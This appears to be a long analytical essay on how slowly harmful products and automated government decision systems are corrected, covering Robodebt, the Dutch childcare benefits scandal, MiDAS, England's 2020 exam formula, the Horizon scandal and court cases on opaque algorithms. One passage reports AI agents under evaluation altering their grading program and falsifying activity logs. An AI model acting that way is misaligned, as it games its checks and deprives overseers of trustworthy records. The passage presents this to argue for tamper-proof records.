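| Vioxx | May 1999 | November 2000 | September 2004 | 5 years | Nearly 4 years |
| CFCs in most US spray cans | 1940s | June 1974 | 1978 | Over 30 years | 4 years |
| CFC production in developed countries | About 1930 | June 1974 | 1996 | About 65 years | Over 21 years |
| Leaded petrol on US roads | February 1923 | May 1925 | January 1996 | 73 years | Nearly 71 years |

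Harm stopped sooner when people could see it. Crashes and malformed limbs attracted attention that extra heart attacks and slightly higher blood lead did not. Harm also stopped sooner when its cause was clear. Merck could offer another explanation for its trial results, while Grünenthal soon had none. Somebody also needed the authority to stop the harm, and a cheap substitute made the decision easier. Passengers could fly on other aircraft, but nobody in 1978 could easily replace the gas in every refrigerator.

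None of these conditions is enough on its own. Chemists knew in the 1920s that alcohol, like lead, could prevent engine knock, yet leaded petrol lasted for most of the century. The FAA had a visible disaster, a known cause and full authority, but it waited for a second crash. Six cases chosen with hindsight can't show how much each condition matters, though the comparison between spray cans and refrigerators is fairly strong evidence that substitutes do.

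Like any average of known failures, these figures probably make correction look faster than it was. If journals retract ten of 100 badly wrong papers after an average of 2.4 years and never retract the rest, the published average is still 2.4 years. The same bias affects the choice of institutions, because people study the regulators and scientific fields that survived their mistakes. Many of those became quick to correct failures only after a slow disaster. The American drug law of 1962 followed thalidomide, and NASA's reporting system followed the TWA crash.

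### What deployed algorithmic systems lack

Some deployed algorithmic systems meet these conditions reasonably well. MCAS was software, and its failures were impossible to miss. Makers of AI medical devices can recall them under existing law.

The benefits program is more typical. Each family sees one refusal letter and can't tell that 49 others went out the same day. This is closer to Vioxx than to thalidomide, because the harm becomes visible only when somebody compares large numbers of cases. If every agency in the country uses the same program, investigators may also have no unaffected group to compare the claimants with, which was Patterson's problem with lead.

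Tracing the cause is harder without a reliable record. An aircraft's flight recorder keeps its data regardless of the crew's wishes, but an agency may not have required its contractor to log how the program reached each decision. AI agents add a new difficulty because they may falsify the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Investigators would therefore need a record that the agents can't access.

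Most software also has no equivalent of the FAA, which can ground every aircraft of one type in the United States. The same model may serve banks, schools and hospitals, each with its own regulator or with none. An airline that parks one type of aircraft can often lease another, but an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers has no cheap substitute for its software.

An aircraft type changes slowly, so the lessons of one inquiry can protect passengers for decades. If the software that runs a benefits program changes every month, investigators who take a year to explain a failure will be describing a version that was replaced months earlier.

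## Wrongful automated decisions by governments, and what ended them

Several governments have run programs much like the hypothetical benefits program, and inquiries and courts have since established who knew what and when. The best-documented cases include Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Michigan's unemployment fraud system (MiDAS) and the formula that set England's exam grades in August 2020. The British government dropped the exam formula four days after students saw their results. The other three systems produced wrong decisions for between 22 months and about 14 years.

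### What the systems calculated

Australian law ties a person's social security payment to what she earns in each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, describes how the scheme used an average instead:

1. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records.
2. Its software divided that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
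3. The software compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited her to prove that she had not under-reported.
5. If she didn't prove it, the department demanded the supposed overpayment back.

Suppose a student receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, her first A$150 of earnings doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces her benefit by 50 cents. From July to December she studies and truthfully reports no earnings. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$1,600 a fortnight. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the tax office records 13 × 1,600 = A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 over 26 fortnights.

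| July to December | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$2,275 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$4,225 |

The department usually added a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$4,647.50. Averaging doesn't harm people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission into Robodebt, explains in The Conversation that it works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

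Claimants who sued in federal court alleged that MiDAS made nearly the same mistake by spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Somebody who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which he claimed benefits. The software then sent him a questionnaire, and if he didn't answer in time it could find him guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment. In the Supreme Court of Michigan case *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the plaintiffs alleged that many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency posted it only to their online accounts. The court had to assume that the allegations were true at that stage of the case.

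The Dutch tax authority combined a complicated program with a simple all-or-nothing rule. A parent who could not document her full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs €11,000, the state pays €10,000, and the parent can prove only €800 of her own €1,000. She would have to repay the full €10,000, about 55 times the roughly €182 she would owe under a proportionate rule.

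From 2013 the Dutch tax authority chose which parents to check using a risk model trained on past cases. For some years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials who reviewed the high-risk applications were not told why the model had selected them. The algorithm was therefore opaque, but the repayment rule was what turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt.

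England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had a harder task, because the pandemic had cancelled the exams. It asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For most classes it then ignored the estimates and worked out how many of each grade the school should get:

P = C + r × (q − p)

P is the predicted share of students with a given grade, and C is the share who got that grade at the same school in recent years. The term q is the share that national patterns would predict from the earlier exam results of this year's class, and p is the same prediction for the school's past classes. The term r is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

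Suppose nobody at a school has had the top grade in three years, and this year's class is slightly stronger than usual, so that q is 4%, p is 3% and r is 0.9. Then P is 0.9%. In a class of 20, that is less than a fifth of one student, so nobody gets the top grade, however brilliant the top-ranked student is. Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates for the smallest classes, which are more common at private schools.

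Robodebt, MiDAS and the exam formula all used an average instead of a fact about the individual. The exam formula kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Ofqual intended, but this did not help a student who was much better than her school's record.

### Who knew, and when

In November 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, reports no evidence that this advice reached the scheme's developer, the Department of Human Services, at the time. But Social Services repeatedly raised the need for new legislation in January and February 2015. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally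 misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand before automation, but from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week. Within about three months, newspapers and social media were full of stories of people with plainly wrong debts, and Australia's main welfare association had written to the minister to explain the fault in averaging. By late January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of the people its online system had dealt with.

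This quick detection should have ended the scheme. The department paused its online system in January, but only to make it easier to use. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, opened his own inquiry. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed them for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that the process had changed since then. In April 2017 he concluded that the system complied with the law, and the department continued the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

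The Ombudsman's inquiry may have done more harm than no inquiry, because it let the government cite an independent watchdog in the scheme's defense. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes's conclusion that neither the Ombudsman nor three other official checks had hindered the scheme. One of these was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, even though its members had repeatedly rejected income averaging when individual claimants appealed. The tribunal did not publish those first-level decisions, so a successful appeal usually helped only the claimant who brought it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the important ones.

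Dutch parents had been losing appeals for years before anyone senior put the problem in writing. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had wronged hundreds of families who used one childminding agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about those families that August, and journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the case from 2018. Unlike the Australian tribunal, the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such cases, had repeatedly accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so an honest official could have believed it was correct.

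In Michigan, lawyers for the unemployed noticed many strange fraud findings within about a year of the software's launch in October 2013, and a federal lawsuit followed in April 2015. It is less clear what the agency's managers knew by then. They would have learned a lot by counting how many findings proved wrong when someone checked them. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from a 22-month period. It reversed about 85% of those the software had made alone and 44% of those involving staff. The staff may have had easier cases, so the gap doesn't show how much they helped, but involving them clearly didn't make the findings reliable.

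There were warnings about England's calculated exam grades before they harmed any students. In July 2020, the House of Commons Education Committee worried that the method would be unfair to disadvantaged students. On August 4, a similar scheme caused an outcry in Scotland, and the Scottish government abandoned it a week later. English students still received their calculated grades on August 13.

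### What stopped them

Deanna Amato learned in January 2019 that she supposedly owed A$2,754 for a student benefit she had received in 2012. According to the legal scholar Carney (2019), she found out because the government had taken her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. It had sent its letters to an old address. Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for her in the Federal Court, and its *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful.

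The government conceded shortly before the hearing, and the court made its orders by consent on November 27, 2019, without any judge having to work out how the software operated. The Canberra Times quotes the finding that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in that amount. The government had stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts a week before the orders.

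The government had changed its mind on advice from the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer, in September. Once somebody had asked for an authoritative opinion, the government took about two months to decide to stop the scheme and do so. Ministers could have asked for the same opinion in February 2015, when they learned from a brief that the policy department thought new legislation was necessary, or in 2017.

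Stopping even at the later date would have spared most of the victims. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, reports that the government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against approximately 433,000 people. If the government had stopped at 99,404 people, about 334,000 others, or 77% of the total, would not have received a debt. The two counts may not cover exactly the same groups, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

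The Dutch rule ended in October 2019, when the Council of State reversed its reading of an unchanged statute and held that the tax authority could reduce an allowance in proportion to the missing payment. The reversal followed two years of growing publicity about what the old reading did to families. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice.

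Michigan's agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015, four months after the federal lawsuit. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lawsuit helped. One claimant, Grant Bauserman, had protested without success since December 2014, when the agency told him he owed $19,910. He filed a class action in September 2015, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings against him void.

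### How long people waited for compensation

The table sets correction time beside time to remedy for all four cases.

| Case | Start | Documented official knowledge | Stop | Correction time | Scale of the harm | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2014, and beyond doubt by January 2017 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | About 433,000 people | More than 8 years; last payments expected in July 2028 |
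| Dutch childcare benefits | 2005 | March 2017 | October 2019 | About 14 years | More than 40,000 parents recognized by 2025 | More than 5 years; unfinished in 2025 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2015 at the latest | August 2015 | 22 months | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed | About 7 years to a settlement for damages |
| England's exam grades | August 13, 2020 | July 2020 | August 17, 2020 | 4 days | About 280,000 lowered grades | Days for the grades; up to a year for some university places |

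The Dutch start date refers to the repayment rule. The risk model came eight years later, and counting from then would make the correction time closer to six years.

Secrecy delayed compensation for Robodebt's victims as well as the end of the scheme. They will have waited twice as long for full compensation as it took to stop the scheme. The government began refunding the money it had collected in 2020, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that group members also received about A$112 million in 2022 from an earlier settlement. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Some supported a more serious allegation, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. Claimants reopened the case, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

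Most people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, which the administrators expect to make by February 2027, or ask for an assessment of their actual losses, which could take until July 2028. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. That is fewer than a third of the people who had unlawful debts. The first settlement did not require people to register, and one objector told the court that many vulnerable people would not realize they now had to. Some of them may never receive a payment from this settlement, in which case Liu's distributive lag would not end for them.

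The Dutch government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, and many were still waiting in 2025 for a decision on their further losses. By then Sandra Palmen, whose memo the tax authority had ignored eight years earlier, was the state secretary responsible for redress. Money cannot repair all of the damage. Families broke up under the debts, and the authorities took some of the affected parents' children into care, although how often the debts were the reason is unclear.

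Michigan refunded about $21 million after its review. Bauserman got his money back in 2015, but he also wanted damages for how the agency had taken it. Nearly seven years after he sued, the state's highest court ruled that he could seek them, and the agency settled for $20 million a few months later.

### Why the exam grades changed within days

Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning. Most could soon find out what their teachers had estimated, and the formula had lowered about 39% of those estimates. Students had classmates in the same position and the support of their teachers, and parents wrote to members of parliament. Within days, students were protesting outside the Department for Education. Ofqual already had the evidence against the formula in its files, so no student had to prove what she would have scored in a cancelled exam.

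The department running Robodebt wrote to each recipient separately and deliberately left the responsible team's phone number off the letters, so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated. People who suspected a mistake had to produce payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 trials, about 40% of recipients made contact. At that rate, 12,000 of the 20,000 people notified each week would not respond, and the software would average their income by default. They would appear in the department's statistics as people who hadn't disputed the debt.

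Ministers could also resolve the exam crisis easily because the teachers' estimates were ready to use, much as cheap substitutes helped to end the use of CFCs in spray cans. Universities were filling their places that week, so each day of delay did obvious harm. Canceling Robodebt, by contrast, would have left a gap in the budget, because the government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

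Robodebt was on front pages by January 2017, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. The government responded by attacking its critics. The Royal Commission found that the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. That tactic works better against people many voters already suspect of cheating than against 18-year-olds with disappointing results.

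The quick reversal created new problems. Teachers had graded generously, and the share of A-levels with one of the two top grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Some courses had too many students, so universities asked some of them to wait a year, which left fewer places for students who applied in 2021. The government had replaced one set of inaccurate grades with another, but it was probably right to do so, since overrating some students was more acceptable than shutting others out of university because of their school's history.

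### Opacity, slow procedure or unwillingness

Even if we generously assume that nobody in charge of Robodebt understood the problem before January 2017, officials knew about it for 34 of the scheme's 52 months, or about two thirds. Officials knew for about four of MiDAS's 22 months and about 31 months of the Dutch rule's 14 years, under a fifth in both cases.

Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that power matters more than speed. The people with the authority to stop it had the information they needed, and some of their officials misled those who asked questions. The evidence from the other two benefit cases is more mixed. In both, most of the delay came before the earliest surviving document showing that managers understood the fault. But documents are a poor guide to what people could have known, and an agency that never counts its overturned decisions can stay ignorant indefinitely.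 A rule suspending the software once a fifth of its reviewed findings were overturned would have stopped MiDAS early, provided that someone had to review a random sample. Relying on appeals would not have worked, because so many people never knew they had anything to appeal.

Slow procedure explains little of how long Robodebt took to correct, since the correction took only two months once the Solicitor-General had advised. It explains much more of how long people waited for a remedy in every benefit case. Michigan's courts spent years deciding whether Bauserman had sued in time and whether the state constitution allowed damages, and neither question required them to understand the software.

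Opacity did contribute, but it was mostly secrecy. No one plainly told Cabinet or the people with debts that the department was averaging yearly income. If they had known, they could have found the error with the arithmetic in the student's example. The Ombudsman knew about the averaging, but officials misled him about whether the process had changed since their lawyers warned against it. The Dutch risk model is the important exception. A parent could not tell that her nationality had raised her score, and it took an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, published in 2020, to establish that the practice was discriminatory.

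Marchant's pacing problem hardly appears in these cases. The law on fortnightly income was older than the software used to breach it, and Robodebt relied on averaging for more than four years, so regulators did not have to keep up with new versions. This supports the argument that existing law covers much of what algorithmic systems do. But it also shows the limits of that argument, because the law favoured the claimants throughout and most of them still paid. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. The slow diffusion of newer techniques, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, would have protected hardly any of them.

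Harari can fairly say that courts, newspapers and elections ended all these failures, and that a state without them might have kept the systems running. But the watchdogs whose job was to react, the bodies closest to his living institutions, did badly. Australia's Ombudsman was expert and independent, but he still depended on the department to tell him the truth. The Royal Commission recommended legally requiring officials to assist him and giving him stronger powers to obtain information. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to him.

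Officials probably don't have much more to lose now than before. The corruption findings came in March 2026, nine years after the Ombudsman's inquiry. The commission cleared four of the six people it investigated. It did not refer the other two for prosecution, because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal court. In the earlier formula for an official's choice, *p* was small and *B* arrived late.

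The cases also suggest that explainable software is not necessarily safe. Robodebt's formula was very easy to explain, and it harmed far more people than the Dutch risk model. An explanation helps only if someone outside the agency gets it in time to object. Ofqual published its exam formula in full, in a report of more than 300 pages, but only on the morning students got their grades. The Robodebt Royal Commission wanted agencies to make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

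## Whether courts can examine opaque systems in time

The Australian government conceded the Robodebt test case, so no judge had to examine the software. Courts often have a harder task, because judges can't open an inquiry on their own initiative and usually see only the evidence the two sides bring.

Suppose Mrs. Jones wants a court to overturn the benefits program's refusal of her claim. She has to know that a program decided it, which her refusal letter may not mention. She needs evidence about how the program works, which the contractor may withhold as a trade secret or may never have recorded. She also needs an expert to interpret that evidence, but even a good one may be unable to explain the refusal if the program learned its own rule. If she wins, the agency may pay her and keep wrongly refusing other claimants, unless the court orders it to stop using the program or her case also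 covers them.

Cost is a further barrier. If an expert charges £30,000 and the agency owes a claimant £2,000, suing alone makes no financial sense. If 500 claimants share the expert, each pays £60. But they have to find each other, and the agency has little reason to help.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed more money than there was in the till, the Post Office made them repay the difference and often accused them of theft or false accounting.

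One of Horizon's bugs came to light in 2015 in Dalmellington, Scotland. A branch employee was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when her screen froze. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. According to the accounts she now had £32,000, so she appeared to be missing £24,000.

The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports about 1,000 convictions over the 16 years to 2015, and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* says about 236 people went to prison. In England and Wales, the Post Office usually brought the prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim of the theft also controlled most of the evidence.

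The Post Office was also best placed to notice the rise in convictions. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, cites reports of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, or about 56 a year, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, or about 8 a year. A sevenfold rise should at least have led someone to check, even if the Post Office believed that the new software was catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed. A defendant who knew only about her own case couldn't point to this rise.

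Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, could make errors. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. The Post Office soon stopped most prosecutions. The people already convicted didn't learn of the advice until November 2020.

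They learned much of what they did from a civil case. In 2017 the High Court combined the claims of 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, into one action. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, and experts for both sides examined it. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust, that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had settled a few days earlier for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs.

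The ruling did not overturn any convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, and by January 2024 the courts had quashed 93, or roughly 30 a year. At that rate the remaining 800 or so would have taken more than 25 years. Then a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, and on May 24, 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. The Act probably cleared a few guilty people too, a risk that ministers accepted.

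After a mass acquittal, someone still has to find the people acquitted. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports 611 convictions quashed under the Act and 174 people who had not answered official letters asking about their convictions. A lawyer for claimants said many were too traumatized to deal with the letters.

More than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in redress by September 30, 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for those with convictions will take new applications until July 2027, some 12 years after the last conviction. The first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covered the harm and the compensation and left blame for later. The police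 are further behind, having interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest by May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say it could take up to five years longer unless they can nearly double the number of investigators.

### The presumption that computers work

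A 1999 change in English law made it harder to challenge Horizon. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors who relied on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the commission's conclusions were wrong.

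Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence otherwise. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant who can show that the software *may* have malfunctioned shifts the burden of proof back to the prosecution. This seemingly low standard was hard to meet in the Horizon cases because the proof was in Fujitsu's records. When the subpostmaster Seema Misra tried to meet it in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's errors but never got most of them, and she went to prison while pregnant.

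The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025. It pointed out that restoring section 69 unchanged could require prosecutors to prove that every text message and email was reliable. It therefore wants any new rule to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not evidence that a device merely records. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because the ministry counts a breathalyser reading as a recording even though a breathalyser also uses software to calculate its result.

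More than a year later, the presumption was still in place. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69 but withdrew it after the minister hinted at another solution. In the next debate, on March 10, peers discussed a change to the rules of criminal procedure that would keep the presumption. Baroness Kidron, quoted by Parallel Parliament, called this a "quick fix" and asked how anyone could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it.

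Restoring section 69 might not be enough either. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes how Narinder Aujla went to prison over a £10,000 shortfall in an older Post Office program called Capture. A jury convicted him in March 1998, when the section was still in force. Another Capture user, Patricia Owen, was also convicted, although her solicitors had commissioned an expert report that identified several faults in the program. One reason may be that courts had interpreted the section generously. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working properly. A right to see the error log would probably have helped these defendants more than a formal duty on the prosecutor to attest that the machine was working.

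The Post Office is contesting appeals against convictions linked to Capture, its pre-Horizon software, even though its chairman told a parliamentary committee that legislation should overturn those convictions together, as it did for Horizon. In Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*, he says the Post Office must follow court rules until Parliament acts.

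### Who bears the cost of secrecy

Secrecy disadvantaged defendants in the Horizon trials and in the best-known American case on a sentencing algorithm. That case concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime, based on their record and answers to a questionnaire. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept secret how it weighted the factors.

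In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis almost three years after his sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts that went into his COMPAS risk score, and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. Judges may still use COMPAS as long as it doesn't decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must receive written warnings with the score, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The court never saw the formula either. A judge who reads the warnings knows that the score may be wrong but can't tell whether it is wrong for a particular defendant.

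Checking the inputs would not have revealed the faults that worried Loomis. If COMPAS gave too much weight to his age, his score could be too high even if every fact on his form was correct. Journalists at ProPublica tested COMPAS in 2016 without its formula, using public records to get the scores of more than 7,000 people in Florida. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the scores had marked black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer disputed that this was the right test of fairness, but the dispute was at least about evidence, which no single defendant could have collected.

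Federal judges in Idaho and Texas were less willing to accept secrecy. Idaho used a formula to set the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many of those budgets fell sharply. The state called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*), and a judge ordered the state to disclose it. Experts then found that the state had built the formula on data so poor that it had thrown out about two thirds of the records. In March 2016 the court held that the formula was arbitrary and violated the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure.

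That took more than four years, but most of the claimants got help sooner because the court temporarily barred the cuts, first for the people who had sued and later for a group of about 4,000. The parties settled in 2017, but officials were still working on a replacement formula several years later.

In Houston, the school district used a program called EVAAS to score teachers by their students' test results, and it sought to dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS, the private company that owned the program, kept the source code secret. The district admitted that it would not promptly correct a known mistake in one teacher's score. Each score depended on all the others, so to correct one, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed every other teacher's score. The teachers' union sued in 2014. In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith let the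 due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. Five months later, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

Smith let SAS keep its code secret. He thought the proper remedy was to stop the district from using a secret score to dismiss people. A judge can rule that way, and a regulator can order a shutdown, without understanding the software.

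The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from several agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government didn't tell people that SyRI had examined their data, and it kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters couldn't evade it. A group of civil rights organizations sued in March 2018, so the case didn't depend on anyone discovering that SyRI had flagged them. In February 2020, the Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended nationwide.

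The Hague judges knew even less about SyRI's model than the Wisconsin judges knew about COMPAS. They reached the opposite result because they counted the government's secrecy against it. How quickly a court can correct an opaque system therefore depends heavily on which side loses when nobody can explain the system. A prosecutor or agency that risks losing will usually find a way to produce its records.

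### The European right to an explanation

Private companies raise a further difficulty because the American right to due process binds only governments. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers companies. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

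A German woman asked for such information after a lender refused her a loan, relying on a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but refused to disclose the weights. It argued that it owed her no explanation because the lender had made the decision. But the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, so only SCHUFA could explain the refusal.

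In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to the benefits contractor if caseworkers nearly always accept the program's recommendation. The agency could reply that caseworkers sometimes overrule the program, but it is uncertain how often they would have to do so for that defense to succeed.

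In a second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, the court explained what the customer must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment gave her a poor credit rating. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

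This kind of explanation would help Mrs. Jones a lot. If the agency told her that the program would have paid her had her March payslip been on file, she could see the mistake at once. Someone who suffers from discrimination would learn less, because "you would have qualified with a higher income" doesn't show whether the program treats women's incomes differently from men's.

The right was also slow to enforce. An Austrian court had found in October 2019 that the credit agency owed the customer more information. She then spent over five years trying to get that ruling carried out, longer than most people would persist in a dispute over a phone contract.

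### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law covers private employers, and *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether it also covers the company that supplies their hiring software. The case is a good test of the argument that existing law already covers most of what AI does. Workday sells recruitment software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts that he began to suspect software when a rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning. He might never have sued if that email had arrived during working hours.

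His rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. If he had a 10% chance of an interview each time, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. With a 3% chance, it would be about one in 21, and many unsuccessful applicants would have the same experience. Even a very unlikely run of rejections wouldn't show that race or age was the cause.

Mobley could show disparate impact without understanding the model. Under this doctrine, a selection method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify it, even if nobody intended to discriminate. For example, if the software put forward 30% of younger applicants but only 20% of those over 40, the older group's rate would be two thirds of the younger group's. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign. To show such a disparity,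 Mobley needs the results for a large number of applicants, which only Workday and its customers have.

He sued Workday in February 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could be liable as an "agent" of the employers who used its tools. In 2025 she let people over 40 across the country join the age claim, and she ordered Workday to identify customers who had switched on certain AI features. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so the group could be very large.

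Lin issued the latest major ruling on June 22, 2026. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), she allowed claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law to proceed, and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that California law shouldn't govern a Texan's application for a job in Texas. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that she disagreed because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs the screening tools in California. If that reading survives, California's law could protect applicants nationwide.

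Workday denies all the claims. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a spokesperson says its tools look only at qualifications and that customers make the hiring decisions. After more than three years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. The case has so far established that general discrimination law can apply to a software supplier, which helps later claimants but has not yet helped anyone the software may have wrongly rejected.

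### What a lawsuit can do that an agency didn't

The table compares the cases by how long the court action took and by how far the main result reached.

| Case | Time to the main ruling | What the challengers got to see | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon civil case | 2 years 9 months from the group order | Fujitsu's error log | 555 claimants at first, then thousands |
| *Loomis* | Almost 3 years from the sentence | The score and the inputs | Future defendants, slightly |
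| Houston teachers | 3 years | Too little to check a score | Teachers across the district |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | 4 years 2 months | The formula and its data | About 4,000 people |
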